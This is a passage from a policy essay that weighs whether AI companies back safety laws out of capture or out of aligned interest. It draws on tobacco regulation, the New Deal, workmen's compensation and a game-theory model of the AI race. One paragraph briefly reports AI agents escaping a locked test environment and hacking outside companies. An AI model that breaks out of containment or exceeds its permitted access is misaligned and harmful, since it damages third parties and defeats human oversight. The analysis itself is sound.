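Yew and Judge see companies using AI safety testing in a similar way. They describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, which are promises of extra safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. But the companies have also called the science of testing too young to support a law. In 2024 Amodei wrote of SB 1047, a California safety bill, that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* similarly objects that, although the government had followed the industry's lead on testing, much of the industry fought SB 1047, which would have required basic documentation and review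 from only the largest companies.

The two claims about testing are compatible, though, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's own engineers but still too crude to be a basis for fines. Calling the science immature indefinitely would count against the companies, but Anthropic, at least, asked for mandatory testing in June 2026. Yew and Judge themselves do not argue that the safety methods fail.

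### Philip Morris and the FDA

In the late 1990s Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, went to court with other tobacco companies to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes. They won in the Supreme Court in 2000. By then Philip Morris had changed sides, and it spent the next nine years helping to write and promote a law to give the FDA the power the court had denied it. Congress passed the law in June 2009, although most of the company's competitors opposed it.

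Companies sometimes support regulation partly because it raises their rivals' costs. Philip Morris sold 50.4 percent of American cigarettes in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. Glantz and his co-authors argue that even a perfect law would have helped the company, because regulation tends to preserve the existing order and Philip Morris led the market. The tobacco law restricted advertising, which smaller brands need to win over Marlboro smokers. It also required FDA approval for new products but exempted those already on sale in February 2007. An AI law that required approval for new models but exempted existing ones would favor established labs in the same way.

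Philip Morris's two largest competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, said the law would preserve Philip Morris's market share, The Washington Times (2009) reported. Two months after the law passed, Reynolds and several others sued to overturn its marketing limits. Philip Morris did not join them, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*.

Philip Morris's internal files, made public through a legal settlement, point to other motives as well. *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) found that executives wanted to repair a public image that was hurting the company's share price, political influence and employee morale. They also hoped to improve its position in lawsuits. The company's market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes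 can be safe, according to UCSF (2005), Malone's university.

Philip Morris also set conditions for its support. In 2000 its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything it could to kill any bill that left out federal protection from damages claims under state law. Barker reports that the company criticized two early FDA bills in public while rallying support for them in private, to avoid seeming to dictate terms to Congress. Anyone relying on its public statements would have thought it opposed the bills.

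The law had mixed results for the public. It let the FDA lower the nicotine in cigarettes and order the removal of harmful ingredients. It also required large graphic warnings and restored the power over marketing that states and cities had lost in 1965. But the FDA could not ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero, and states could no longer set their own standards for the product. The law banned fruit and candy flavors immediately but left menthol for the FDA to consider later. The agency proposed a menthol ban in 2022 and never completed it. Global Tobacco Index (2025) attributes the indefinite delay of rules that health groups overwhelmingly supported to industry pressure.

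Philip Morris's share of the cigarette market did not grow after the law passed and has since slipped below half, although Reynolds's purchase of Lorillard in 2015 and the spread of vaping make it hard to isolate the law's effect. Competitors had mostly predicted that the law would freeze the market, and a slow decline from 50 percent doesn't refute that prediction.

Capture explains some clauses of the law, such as the exemption for existing products, better than the law as a whole. A company that only wanted to protect its market share had no reason to let the FDA cut nicotine, which could shrink the entire market. Accommodation explains the nicotine provision better, since Philip Morris faced lawsuits and a hostile public and had reason to expect something worse. The most persuasive objection from Glantz and his co-authors concerns timing. Health groups negotiated the main terms when Republicans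 seemed likely to run Washington for years, and did not reopen them after the Democrats won in 2008. If those groups could have won a stronger law in 2009, Philip Morris gained a great deal by settling early.

### What AI policy experts fear

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists worried more about large companies wanting rules that are too lax, whereas public argument about AI and capture usually assumes they want rules that are too strict. The paper draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with people who follow AI policy closely, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and researchers at think tanks in the United States and Europe. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted from it, then showed each interviewee a list of channels of influence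 and asked which ones mattered most.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research and researchers that officials then rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only favorable ones | 9 |
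| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, jointly hosted events and ties to journalists | 7 |

Only four interviewees thought donations were important, but the interviews predate the AI industry's large political funds. The counts also come from a small, non-random sample. The researchers approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the interviews record how the companies look from outside.

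Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and reliance on self-regulation. One described companies trying to move legal duties from the developers of general models to the businesses that use them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) suggests that this could reduce safety. In its mathematical model, one firm builds a general AI system and another adapts it to a particular use. A weak safety standard that binds only the second firm can leave the product less safe than no regulation would, whereas a suitable standard for both firms improves safety and performance.

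Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developors had no market to defend because their products were not yet commercially successful. That was a fair point in early 2024, but by the fall of 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public. Another said that regulatory barriers to entry don't apply when training a model costs a billion dollars. This is still a good argument about start-ups that want to train frontier models, since the training cost would deter them far more than $20 million in compliance costs. The argument is weaker for companies that build on someone else's open weights at a fraction of the cost.

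The former congressional staffer described a cheaper tactic, in which a large company may ask lawmakers to require whatever it already does, so that it spends almost nothing to comply while its competitors have to catch up. Such a law could still be a good one if what the company already does is worth requiring.

### The charge against AI companies

David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture depends on several claims. Safety laws have fixed costs that large labs can bear more easily than small ones. The labs can shape those laws because legislators need their expertise. The laws will therefore favor the labs, and that is why the labs support them. The public ends up with less competition and little extra safety.

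The claim about fixed costs is correct for any law without an exemption, as the experience of drug companies and banks shows. The claim about influence is at least as strong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thomas Metcalf's 2025 argument that AI is especially open to capture because it changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the resources and know much more than their regulators do. Wei and colleagues also found that regulators depend on industry knowledge. The former staffer told them that companies like to argue over technical details, where officials are likely to lose.

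It is harder to show that the resulting laws favor the labs. Anthropic's main competitors are OpenAI and Google, which can also afford auditors. Amodei rejected the charge in October 2025, saying that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting smaller developers. This is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't cover those that offer a cheaper substitute, often with open weights. A company can want to help its customers and hold back substitutes for its product, as Stigler's butter producers wanted to encourage bread and suppress margarine.

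Even if a law favors Anthropic, that would not show why Anthropic supports it. A lab that feared a careless competitor would back much the same testing law as a lab that wanted to burden that competitor. Such a law may still benefit the public overall. If it prevented a serious accident but put a few start-ups out of business, most people would probably accept that trade-off, as they do for medicines.

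The policy analyst Dean Ball doubts that AI companies support regulation in order to keep out competitors. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball writes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, and that large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. This is useful evidence, but it mostly concerns companies that, unlike Anthropic, were not asking for new laws. Ball's own worry about capture is that teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others whose work AI threatens could press a central AI regulator to protect it. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* adds that an agency set up to prevent catastrophes could gradually come to regulate everyday uses of AI. Ball therefore opposes the kind of regulator that some of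 the companies want.

Opponents of regulation have their own reasons to allege capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations serve their interests. One of their examples is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had pledged money to candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy." They also cite a 2021 study by Adler, which found that complaints of capture had helped legitimize deregulating Boston's ride-for-hire trade. No safety law can pass if a large lab's support is enough to discredit it and the lab's opposition is enough to show that it is unworkable. An accusation of capture is more useful when it identifies a particular clause, such as an exemption for models already on sale, because legislators can remove the clause and see whether the company still supports the bill.

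## Cross-class alliances and the dispute over the New Deal

In a cross-class alliance, some employers side with workers against other employers, whereas in accusations of capture, the conflict is usually between an industry and the public. Anyone who claims to have found such an alliance should be able to name the employers and workers who gain, what each of them gets, and the employers who lose.

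Two hypothetical canneries each have a payroll of $10 million a year. The first spends $400,000 on pensions for its retired workers, and the second spends nothing. Congress then taxes both at 3 percent of payroll to fund public pensions, so each pays $300,000. The first cannery can cut its own pensions by the $300,000 the government now provides, which leaves its total costs unchanged. The second cannery's owners lose because their costs rise by $300,000, which shrinks the first cannery's disadvantage from $400,000 to $100,000. Workers at the first cannery get a public pension that they keep if they change jobs or the company fails, and workers at the second get a pension for the first time.

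This is a way of raising rivals' costs that also benefits workers, who bring votes the first cannery doesn't have. But the result depends on how much the first cannery was already spending. If its pensions had cost only $100,000, it could save no more than that, and the law would leave it paying $200,000 more than before. It would no longer be at a disadvantage to its rival, but both would have higher costs.

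### Employers who want their competitors taxed

In *Arranged Alliance*, Swenson applies this reasoning to the New Deal, the reforms that President Franklin Roosevelt and Congress enacted in the 1930s. Many American companies complained about "chiselers," competitors that undercut them through cut-throat labor practices. Reformers believed that the companies being undercut would come to like minimum labor standards, old-age and unemployment insurance, and even legal protection for unions, because these laws would raise the chiselers' labor costs too.

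In Swenson's account, the pressure for the New Deal came from voters and mass movements, not from business. Reformers expected business to support the laws after they passed, and had learned from earlier reforms not to take business organizations' protests too seriously. They also expected the public's sense of emergency to fade, and thought an alliance with employers would protect the laws when it did. The expected delay in business support makes the theory hard to test, because employers who had simply lost and adapted would also have come to speak well of the laws.

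Swenson's *Capitalists Against Markets* compares the United States with Sweden. In the American system, which he calls *segmentalism*, individual large companies offered better pay and benefits than the market required to attract and keep good workers. This left them vulnerable to cheaper competitors, especially when sales fell. Under Swedish *solidarism*, the employers' confederation tried to keep wages in line across companies and stop its members from outbidding one another for scarce workers. Companies could get around those limits by offering pensions and sick pay, so a state program that gave every worker the same benefits made the limits easier to enforce.

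American companies with good benefits wanted the state to raise costs for their low-cost competitors. Swedish employers wanted it to stop costly competition for workers, which, in Swenson's view, is why they were content with the Social Democrats' social insurance laws.

In *The Politics of Social Risk* (2003), the political scientist Isabela Mares attributes employers' support for social insurance to the skills they need and the risks their workers face. A worker who spends years learning a skill that only one industry uses takes a risk, because the skill loses its value if the jobs disappear. Unemployment insurance reduces that risk, so employers who need such workers have a reason to want it. Employers in risky industries have another reason. If builders lay off 10 percent of their workers each year and banks lay off 2 percent, an insurance fund to which both contribute at the same rate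 makes banks pay for some of the builders' layoffs. But large companies with skilled workers also want to control their own benefits, which help them keep staff, so they may prefer a company plan to a public one even if the public one is cheaper.

### The Social Security Act as a test

Congress passed the Social Security Act in August 1935. It created a national system of old-age insurance, pushed the states into setting up unemployment insurance, and gave them grants for poor old people and dependent children. The tax for old-age insurance started at 2 percent of pay, half from the employer and half from the worker. The original schedule raised it to 6 percent by 1948, so employers would eventually pay the 3 percent used in the cannery example.

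Some prominent executives helped the Social Security bill. The cabinet committee that drafted it had an advisory council with five employers, among them Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak and Gerard Swope of General Electric. J. Douglas Brown, who helped write the old-age provisions, recalled that these employers' support encouraged hesitant members of the committee. Henry Harriman, president of the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted to negotiate. The Business Advisory Council, a group of executives attached to the Commerce Department, leaned toward accepting unemployment insurance. L. C. Morrow, who spoke for a publishers' association, told the Senate after an informal survey of 24 industries that industry as a whole favored the aims of social security. Swenson thinks many more executives supported the bill than spoke up.

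Hacker and Pierson think there was very little business support for Social Security beyond what was visible. Folsom, who had no reason to play down business support, estimated that "only about five per cent of employers" wanted anything like it. He said Roosevelt was "lucky to get five to go on a committee." The National Association of Manufacturers opposed the bill from the beginning, and in May 1935 the Chamber abandoned Harriman's cautious approach and came out against it. Morrow praised the bill's aims but asked for "very slow action" on it. Edwin Witte, the act's chief architect, observed that business witnesses would endorse the idea of social security, attack the details and ask Congress to wait, because openly fighting such a popular bill was unwise.

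Private remarks also cast doubt on the Business Advisory Council's support for unemployment insurance. In October 1934 Robert Lund, the chairman of NAM, told a private meeting of employers that nearly all the council's members thought they should oppose it, but that "Their disposition is to support something which they themselves don't believe in." He asked his listeners not to repeat this. Lund wanted business to fight, so he may have exaggerated how many members secretly agreed with him. But he was on the council, and he was speaking to people who could have corrected him.

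Folsom's own words are more ambiguous. When he criticized the Chamber for fighting the bill, he argued that legislation was "inevitable." Hacker and Pierson take remarks like this as signs of accommodation. But an executive who wanted Social Security could have said the same thing, because inevitability is a better argument than praise for persuading colleagues who hate a bill.

The friendly employers' influence on the bill is easier to establish. All five on the advisory council backed a plan that might have given Washington more control over unemployment insurance, and they wanted workers to help pay for the insurance. The cabinet committee rejected both ideas. The officials had set up the council in November 1934, after doing most of the work on the bill.

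### The Clark amendment

Employers came closest to winning a major change with an amendment named after Senator Bennett Clark of Missouri. It would have let companies with their own pension plans opt out of old-age insurance. An insurance firm, Towers, Perrin, Forster & Crosby, led the campaign, and supporters listed more than 100 companies said to be in favor, including Gulf Oil and Borden. The Senate adopted the amendment. Roosevelt and the House negotiators rejected it because it could have left the public program with the workers most expensive to insure, and the Senate gave way.

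The campaign for the Clark amendment is good evidence that employers cared about control over pensions, but it doesn't show that they minded taxing their rivals. It seems to damage Swenson's case, because the companies that should have welcomed the act were trying to get out of it, but an exemption for themselves would still have left their competitors paying the tax. The first cannery would spend $400,000 either way, all of it on its own pensions with the amendment, or $300,000 on the tax and $100,000 on topping up the public pension without it. It would want the exemption to keep control of its pensions. Companies used pensions to reward long service and, in some cases, to discourage workers from joining unions, and they could do neither with a public pension.

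A bigger problem for Swenson is that few companies could have gained. Hacker and Pierson calculate that private plans outside the railroads, which were to have a separate federal program, covered no more than about 5 percent of the civilian workforce. Most of these plans promised nothing definite, and the company could withhold the pension whenever it liked. Few ordinary wage earners ever received one. So most companies with a plan were probably more like the first cannery with a $100,000 pension bill, which the new tax would leave worse off.

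There is also little sign that reformers designed the act for such companies. Witte wrote that the cabinet committee had paid "little attention" to how private pensions would fit with old-age insurance. He warned that violent opposition from either employers or unions would cause trouble later for unemployment insurance. This warning is the best direct evidence that Hacker and Pierson find in Swenson's work, but in the same statement Witte said the measure could probably pass "whether a single employer is for it or not."

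### Power over investment

If business disliked Social Security so much, its defeat in 1935 after decades of winning needs an explanation. Hacker and Pierson explain it in terms of *structural power*, the influence companies have because governments fear losing their investment. A legislator who expects a tax to drive a factory away may drop the idea before any lobbyist calls. Companies exercise the more familiar *instrumental power* through lobbying, donations and friends in office.

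Companies have more structural power when they can easily leave, and moving to another state is much easier than moving to another country. Their power also depends on the policy, since officials have little to fear from a program that costs companies nothing. Officials learn from it only that investors are unhappy, so companies still need lobbyists to get the particular clauses they want.

Until 1929 the states made nearly all American social policy, and they competed for the same factories. Only six states had passed old-age pension laws by then, all with small benefits that counties could decline to offer. About 1,000 people nationwide received these pensions. Fifteen states passed minimum wages for women, but Massachusetts was the only one in the industrial Midwest and Northeast, and it relied on publicity for enforcement. Laws that employers wanted or could accept, such as compensation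 for injuries at work, fared much better.

The states were willing to spend on other things. Between 1902 and 1927, schools and roads grew from 41.5 to 52.1 percent of state and local spending, while public welfare fell from 3.3 to 1.9 percent. Reformers wrote model laws and tried to negotiate compacts so several states could act at once, which suggests they also saw competition between states as the obstacle. Hacker and Pierson admit that indirect influence is hard to prove conclusively. Business groups also lobbied against pensions, and courts struck down some social laws, so fear of losing investment cannot explain every defeat.

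The Depression took away much of this power. Investment had already collapsed, so threats to withhold it were less frightening, and a company could not escape a federal tax by moving to another state. Employers had to depend on lobbying just as their allies were losing office. By 1933 a third of workers had no job. The Democrats had won the House by 311 seats to 116 the year before, and they gained more seats in each of the next two elections. A movement led by Francis Townsend, a California doctor, demanded $200 a month for every retired person over 60. Employers who endorsed Social Security might have been comparing it with Townsend's plan.

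Employers still had some influence over the act. Officials worried about business confidence and phased in some of the payroll taxes. Southern Democrats, who held powerful positions in Congress, did far more to limit the law. They represented an economy that relied on cheap labor and helped keep unemployment insurance under state control. Congress also left farm and domestic workers out of social insurance, which excluded about three-fifths of Black workers. Southern employers therefore got more from the politicians who spoke for them than Folsom and Swope got from their seats on the advisory council.

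Once the act was in force, employers began to adapt. In a 1939 *Fortune* survey of executives, only 17.3 percent wanted to repeal Social Security, though only 24.3 percent wanted to keep it unchanged. Companies learned to subtract the public pension from the one they had promised. Since the first retirees received far more than their taxes had paid for, this amounted to a subsidy for the companies. High wartime taxes made pension plans a useful tax shelter, wage controls encouraged companies to offer benefits instead of raises, and unions demanded pensions for manual workers. The number of companies in the first cannery's position grew quickly, and many of them came to favor larger public pensions.

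Some of this later support was still tactical. After the war the Chamber of Commerce proposed to cover all old people immediately with a minimum benefit. It hoped to use up the program's reserve fund, which it feared would pay for higher benefits, and to keep the program from growing. The Eisenhower administration showed no interest, and the plan failed.

By about 1950, something close to the alliance Swenson describes existed. Hacker and Pierson accept that some companies had come to support Social Security sincerely. But they deny that reformers foresaw this in detail or planned the act around it, because much of the change came from tax rules, union demands and a war that nobody in 1935 could have counted on.

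### Protagonists, consenters and antagonists

*Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States* (Korpi 2006) sorts the participants in such disputes by when they became involved. *Protagonists* propose a policy and get it onto the agenda. *Consenters* accept it later, perhaps after winning changes or because they fear voters. *Antagonists* oppose it throughout. Korpi regards only the protagonists' support as evidence that they wanted the policy for its own sake. He expects employers to be consenters at most, since public benefits tend to reduce the advantage that wealth gives them in markets.

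In 1935 NAM was an antagonist. The Chamber looked like a consenter until its members overruled Harriman. Folsom and Harriman were consenters. So was Swope, although he had earlier been the protagonist of a different plan, in which trade associations would run benefits under loose government supervision. He told Congress in 1931 that industry should "take care of its own" problems. The companies behind the Clark amendment are hard to classify because they accepted the program for everyone except themselves. No large group of employers was a protagonist of the act that passed.

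Korpi finds much the same in Mares's cases. Mares separates alliances in which employers and unions both get their first choice of policy from those in which one side settles for its second, and she concludes that employers "were not 'agenda setters.'" She allows one exception, German disability insurance in the 1880s. When France was preparing compulsory social insurance in the 1920s, large and small employers united against it.

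The order in which countries adopted their programs also poses a problem for the argument from skills. If employers backed social insurance to encourage workers to learn specialized skills, unemployment insurance should have come early. Korpi ranked the first laws on accidents, sickness and unemployment by order of adoption in each European country he studied. Accident insurance had an average rank of 1.2, sickness insurance 2.2 and unemployment insurance 2.8. None of the countries adopted unemployment insurance first. Korpi's explanation is that unemployment benefits let workers hold out for better pay, which employers would want to avoid. But unemployment is also harder to insure than accidents because it can hit a whole economy at once, which might have delayed the programs even if employers had been more supportive.

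Korpi's categories describe behavior well but are less useful for telling what a consenter wants. A company that would gladly pay a tax if its competitors paid too may leave the proposal to a union, because its investors and fellow employers would resent it for going first. It would then count as a consenter, as would a company that hated the tax but gave in. An opponent may also propose a program to prevent a larger one, as happened with Medicare.

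The two sides clash most directly over Sweden. Korpi accuses Swenson of circular reasoning, saying he infers what Swedish employers wanted from the laws they accepted and then uses those wants to explain the laws. Korpi also cites historians' archival work on how employers behaved in private. From 1933 to 1953, the heads of Sweden's five largest multinational companies ran a secretive "Directors' Club" that tried to remove the Social Democratic government. Another group of business leaders, formed in 1942, channeled money to the Conservative and Liberal parties, some of it from the employers' confederation's fund for industrial disputes.

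This refutes the idea that Swedish employers had withdrawn from party politics. It is weaker evidence about social insurance, because an executive could want the Social Democrats out of office over taxes or wages and still be content with their pension laws. In 1946, for example, employers supported a pension reform without an income test, which was more generous than what some leading Social Democrats wanted. Korpi replies that by then the Conservatives had suffered a string of election defeats, all the parties had agreed on higher pensions, and an income test would have excluded many of the Conservatives' own voters. Both readings of 1946 are plausible. Employers' position on the next big pension law is less ambiguous, since they fought it through the late 1950s. It passed in 1959 by a single vote.

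### How employers are organized

Harriman's defeat at the Chamber suggests that what employers will accept also depends on how they are organized. *Does the Organization of Capital Matter?* (2004), by the political scientists Cathie Jo Martin and Duane Swank, found that rich democracies spent more on job training and placement where employers belonged to broad, centralized associations that negotiated with unions and the government. The paper also found that Danish companies that belonged to an employers' association were more likely to take part in public training programs, but membership made no such difference in Britain, where the associations were weaker and more fragmented.

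Part of their explanation is that a broad association helps executives work out what they want. They spend years discussing the same problems with unions, officials and other employers, and come to see benefits they would have missed on their own. The association can also offer one member something in return for accepting a disadvantage, and it can promise the government that its members will keep to a deal. Where several associations compete for members, each has a reason to oppose anything that angers some members. Harriman could open negotiations over Social Security, but he couldn't commit the Chamber to the result, let alone NAM.

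It is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the associations themselves, because countries with well-organized employers also tend to have strong unions and proportional representation, which Korpi argues helped left-wing parties into government. Employers in those countries may have accepted more because they faced stronger opponents. The difference among Danish companies is more persuasive because they all operated under the same government, though companies already interested in training may have been more likely to join an association. The AI industry resembles the American pattern more than the Danish one. Its chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers lobby separately and disagree about basic questions, so one company's promise to accept a tax doesn't commit the others.

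### What employers accept

In *Interest-Seeking as Sense-Making*, Münnich (2011) argues that employers in a crisis often could not know which policy would help them, although much of the dispute assumes that they did. Companies suffering from cut-throat competition in the early 1930s might have asked for price regulation or public works instead of unemployment insurance. Münnich traces the choice to the 1920s, when employers had become more receptive to the idea that industries should cooperate to stabilize the economy. This uncertainty matters for both sides of the dispute, because even an executive who only wants to avoid something worse has to judge which compromise is the least bad. An AI company considering a new tax on AI has to make similar guesses with less experience to draw on.

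The New Deal shows that employers can come to accept redistribution and even profit from it. They did so only after a political defeat, once a national tax covered most of their competitors, repeal looked hopeless, and they could fit their own pensions around the public one. A U.S. state that wants to tax AI companies today would lack the advantage Washington had in 1935, because the companies could threaten to build elsewhere. A federal tax would be harder to escape, though AI companies might still threaten to move abroad, which few American canneries could have done.

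Employers have been much less flexible about control. American companies sought the Clark amendment to keep control of their pension plans, and in Sweden the fiercest fight of the later twentieth century was over ownership. In 1976 the main Swedish union confederation proposed union-controlled funds that would acquire shares in private companies. The Social Democrats presented a much weaker version in the 1980s. Korpi recounts that employers' organizations still held huge street demonstrations against it from 1983 to 1985, and that many of the country's leading executives marched.

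Historians still disagree about how many American employers would have chosen Social Security over no law, and the available figures are weak evidence. Folsom's 5 percent was one executive's estimate, Morrow's survey was informal, and when *Fortune* asked executives in 1939, their companies had already been paying the tax for two years.

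## Interest alignment: when a company gains from being bound

Most employers who came to like Social Security did so after losing the fight over it. A few laws suit companies from the start. When such a law also serves the public, a company's support for it is a case of interest alignment, provided the public's gain doesn't depend on driving out the company's rivals or weakening the rule.

Suppose a safety law costs an AI developer $20 million a year but prevents accidents at other labs that would have cost it $30 million in lost sales. The developer comes out $10 million ahead, and the public avoids the accidents. This is interest alignment if the developer would still gain when the law's safety tests were strict and every competitor stayed in business. Under capture, the developer might make the same $10 million because the law closed its smaller competitors, or because its lobbyists had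 removed the tests that made the law useful. An altruistic developer would back the law even if it prevented only $5 million in lost sales.

Alignment is harder to tell from altruism when a company's owners care about safety for its own sake. Founders who would gladly give up $20 million a year to make a disaster less likely are better off with the law by their own values, even though the company loses money. But this alignment lasts only while those founders are in charge, whereas new owners who cared only about money would still want a law that saved the company $30 million.

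Customers give AI companies another reason to want a law. They cannot inspect an AI model, so a developer that spends heavily on safety has trouble proving it, and mandatory audits would help it earn a return on that spending. One company's accident can also frighten customers away from the others. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned against dismissing this as one company's failure and said similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

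Employees matter too, because AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and calls the result a "race to the top." This probably works best for practices that are easy to copy. A competitor may publish a risk report to win over recruits, but it is unlikely to delay a model by three months for them. Some employees also think their own company does too little. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that the head of Anthropic's alignment science team publicly agreed about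 the danger.

### Workmen's compensation

The clearest historical case of alignment is workmen's compensation, the insurance for injuries at work that most American states adopted between 1911 and 1920. Before then, an injured worker had to prove the employer negligent. Even then, the employer could avoid paying by proving that the worker had known about the danger, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured worker had also been careless. The economic historian Price Fishback reports that about half the families of workers killed in accidents received nothing, and the rest received about a year's income on average.

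Under the new laws, employers paid set benefits for every injury, no matter who was at fault, and in most states workers gave up the right to sue for negligence. Injured workers received more on average than before, yet employers appear to have supported the change. According to a passage by the historian James Weinstein that Hacker and Pierson quote, 95 percent of the 25,000 employers to whom the manufacturers' association NAM sent questionnaires in 1910 favored automatic compensation. The passage does not give the number of replies, and it is unlikely that all 25,000 employers answered. NAM itself endorsed workmen's compensation in 1911, though it later fought Social Security and Medicare.

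Employers wanted predictable costs most of all. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) shows how unpredictable accident costs had become. The number of states with laws limiting employers' defenses in non-railroad accident cases rose from seven in 1900 to 23 by 1911. Over the same period, the number of these cases in state supreme courts rose from 154 to 490 a year. Premiums for accident and liability insurance more than tripled after inflation, partly because employers bought more coverage.

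Liability costs rose even for careful employers. A 1905 law in Washington State required "reasonable" safeguards on machinery, but the state's supreme court ruled that this meant every safeguard necessary to prevent accidents, so an injury from a machine implied that a safeguard was missing. The court heard six employers' liability cases in 1904 and 35 in 1905. By 1910, insuring a new model plant with every safety device installed cost $1.50 per $100 of payroll, up from 45 cents.

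Employers also passed much of the cost of the new benefits on to workers. Nonunion coal miners' wages fell by as much as their expected benefits rose, while union miners' wages fell much less. Nonunion workers could still be better off, because few of them had been able to buy enough accident insurance on their own. Insurance companies gained too. Their sales of workers' compensation policies grew from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, far more than the $41.5 million that Fishback and Kantor estimate they lost in liability premiums.

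Only a statute could bind employers and workers to this exchange in advance, even if nearly everyone gained from it. Some employers tried to arrange it privately, but courts refused to enforce contracts in which workers gave up, before any accident, the right to sue, and 28 states had passed laws to the same effect. Employers could offer benefits after an accident in return for a promise not to sue. But workers with strong cases could refuse the money and go to court, so employers would still face large awards and would also be paying workers who would otherwise have received nothing. AI developers face a similar obstacle, since Amodei says that some agreements among companies to slow down are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

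Some employers supported no-fault compensation reluctantly. In 1910, employers' groups in Ohio bitterly fought bills to widen their liability and asked for a commission to study the system instead. Many employers would probably have kept the old system if their defenses in court had been secure, but unions and judges had already made it so expensive and erratic that a no-fault law was an improvement. A legislature can therefore align a company's interests with regulation by changing what happens if no new law passes. An AI developer has more reason to want a safety statute if it faces unpredictable jury awards than if nobody can sue it.

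Employers who agreed on the principle still fought over benefit levels. In Alabama in 1919, a Senate bill offered injured workers 60 percent of their earnings, up to $17.50 a week. The manager of the state's manufacturers' association said this would force companies to stay out of the system or accept a heavy handicap. Employers got the figures down to 50 percent and $12 (Fishback and Kantor 2000, *The Battles over Benefit Levels, 1910-1930*). Employers in most states pressed for low weekly maximums, and some tried to make workers pay part of the premiums. Employers in dangerous industries had the most to lose from generous benefits and managed to hold them down.

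They did not always need to win a vote, because inflation could reduce the real value of benefits. Texas set its maximum benefit in 1913 and did not change it for ten years. By 1920, expected benefits there had fallen by nearly a third in real terms.

A company can have these disputes and still genuinely support a law. If a law is worth $10 million to a company, the company can want it and still spend $1 million trying to make it worth $12 million. Likewise, an AI developer that lobbies to soften one clause of a safety bill may still prefer the whole bill to no law. But even a developer that sincerely wants a law may be a poor guide to how strict it should be.

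### The race as a game

Companies in a race may want a law because it would also bind their competitors. Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to race or hold back for safety. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because accidents are more likely and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
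| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that made both developers hold back would raise each one's payoff from 2 to 3, so each has a selfish reason to support it, even though each would race without it.

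An agreement alone would not be enough, since each developer could still gain 1 by breaking it. A fine for racing solves the problem if it is larger than 1 and the government catches every offender. If the government catches only one in four, the fine has to be more than 4. A developer that wants the law to work therefore has a reason to want inspectors too. Amodei's plan relies on evaluators inside the labs to verify any slowdown, and Anthropic has accepted them without waiting for its competitors. Letting evaluators in is a much smaller disadvantage than falling behind, so the game does not rule out a developer doing it alone.

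The game also fits what many people in the industry say. *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab can slow down alone. Axios reported in July that Sam Altman had said pacing AI as it becomes more capable "is in everyone's interest." Someone who doesn't want to slow down at all could say the same thing, since the game gives every developer an excuse to keep racing until a law arrives.

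The result depends on the payoffs, which companies may see differently. An executive who thinks the dangers are exaggerated might value mutual racing at 3.5 and would then oppose the law. A chipmaker sells to everyone who races, so it doesn't face this choice.

A slowdown can also be worth more to the company in front. Karpf says that was Anthropic, which had just had two profitable quarters in a row when Amodei made the proposal, but also grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. If a law fixed everyone's position, the leader might get a payoff of 3.5 and its competitor 2.5, and both would still prefer that to racing. If the competitor got only 1.5, it would have good reason to call the law a trick. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's proposal, which suggests they did not see it as a trick, though a company that is behind may also welcome a pause to catch up.

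### A rival outside the law

An American law cannot make a Chinese developer hold back. Suppose such a developer keeps racing whatever the two American companies do, and let *r* be the chance that it overtakes them because they slowed down. If it overtakes them, each American company gets 1, the payoff for holding back alone. Otherwise each gets 3. On average, the law is worth 3(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 3 − 2*r*, to each company. Racing is still worth 2, so the American companies support the law only when *r* is below one half.

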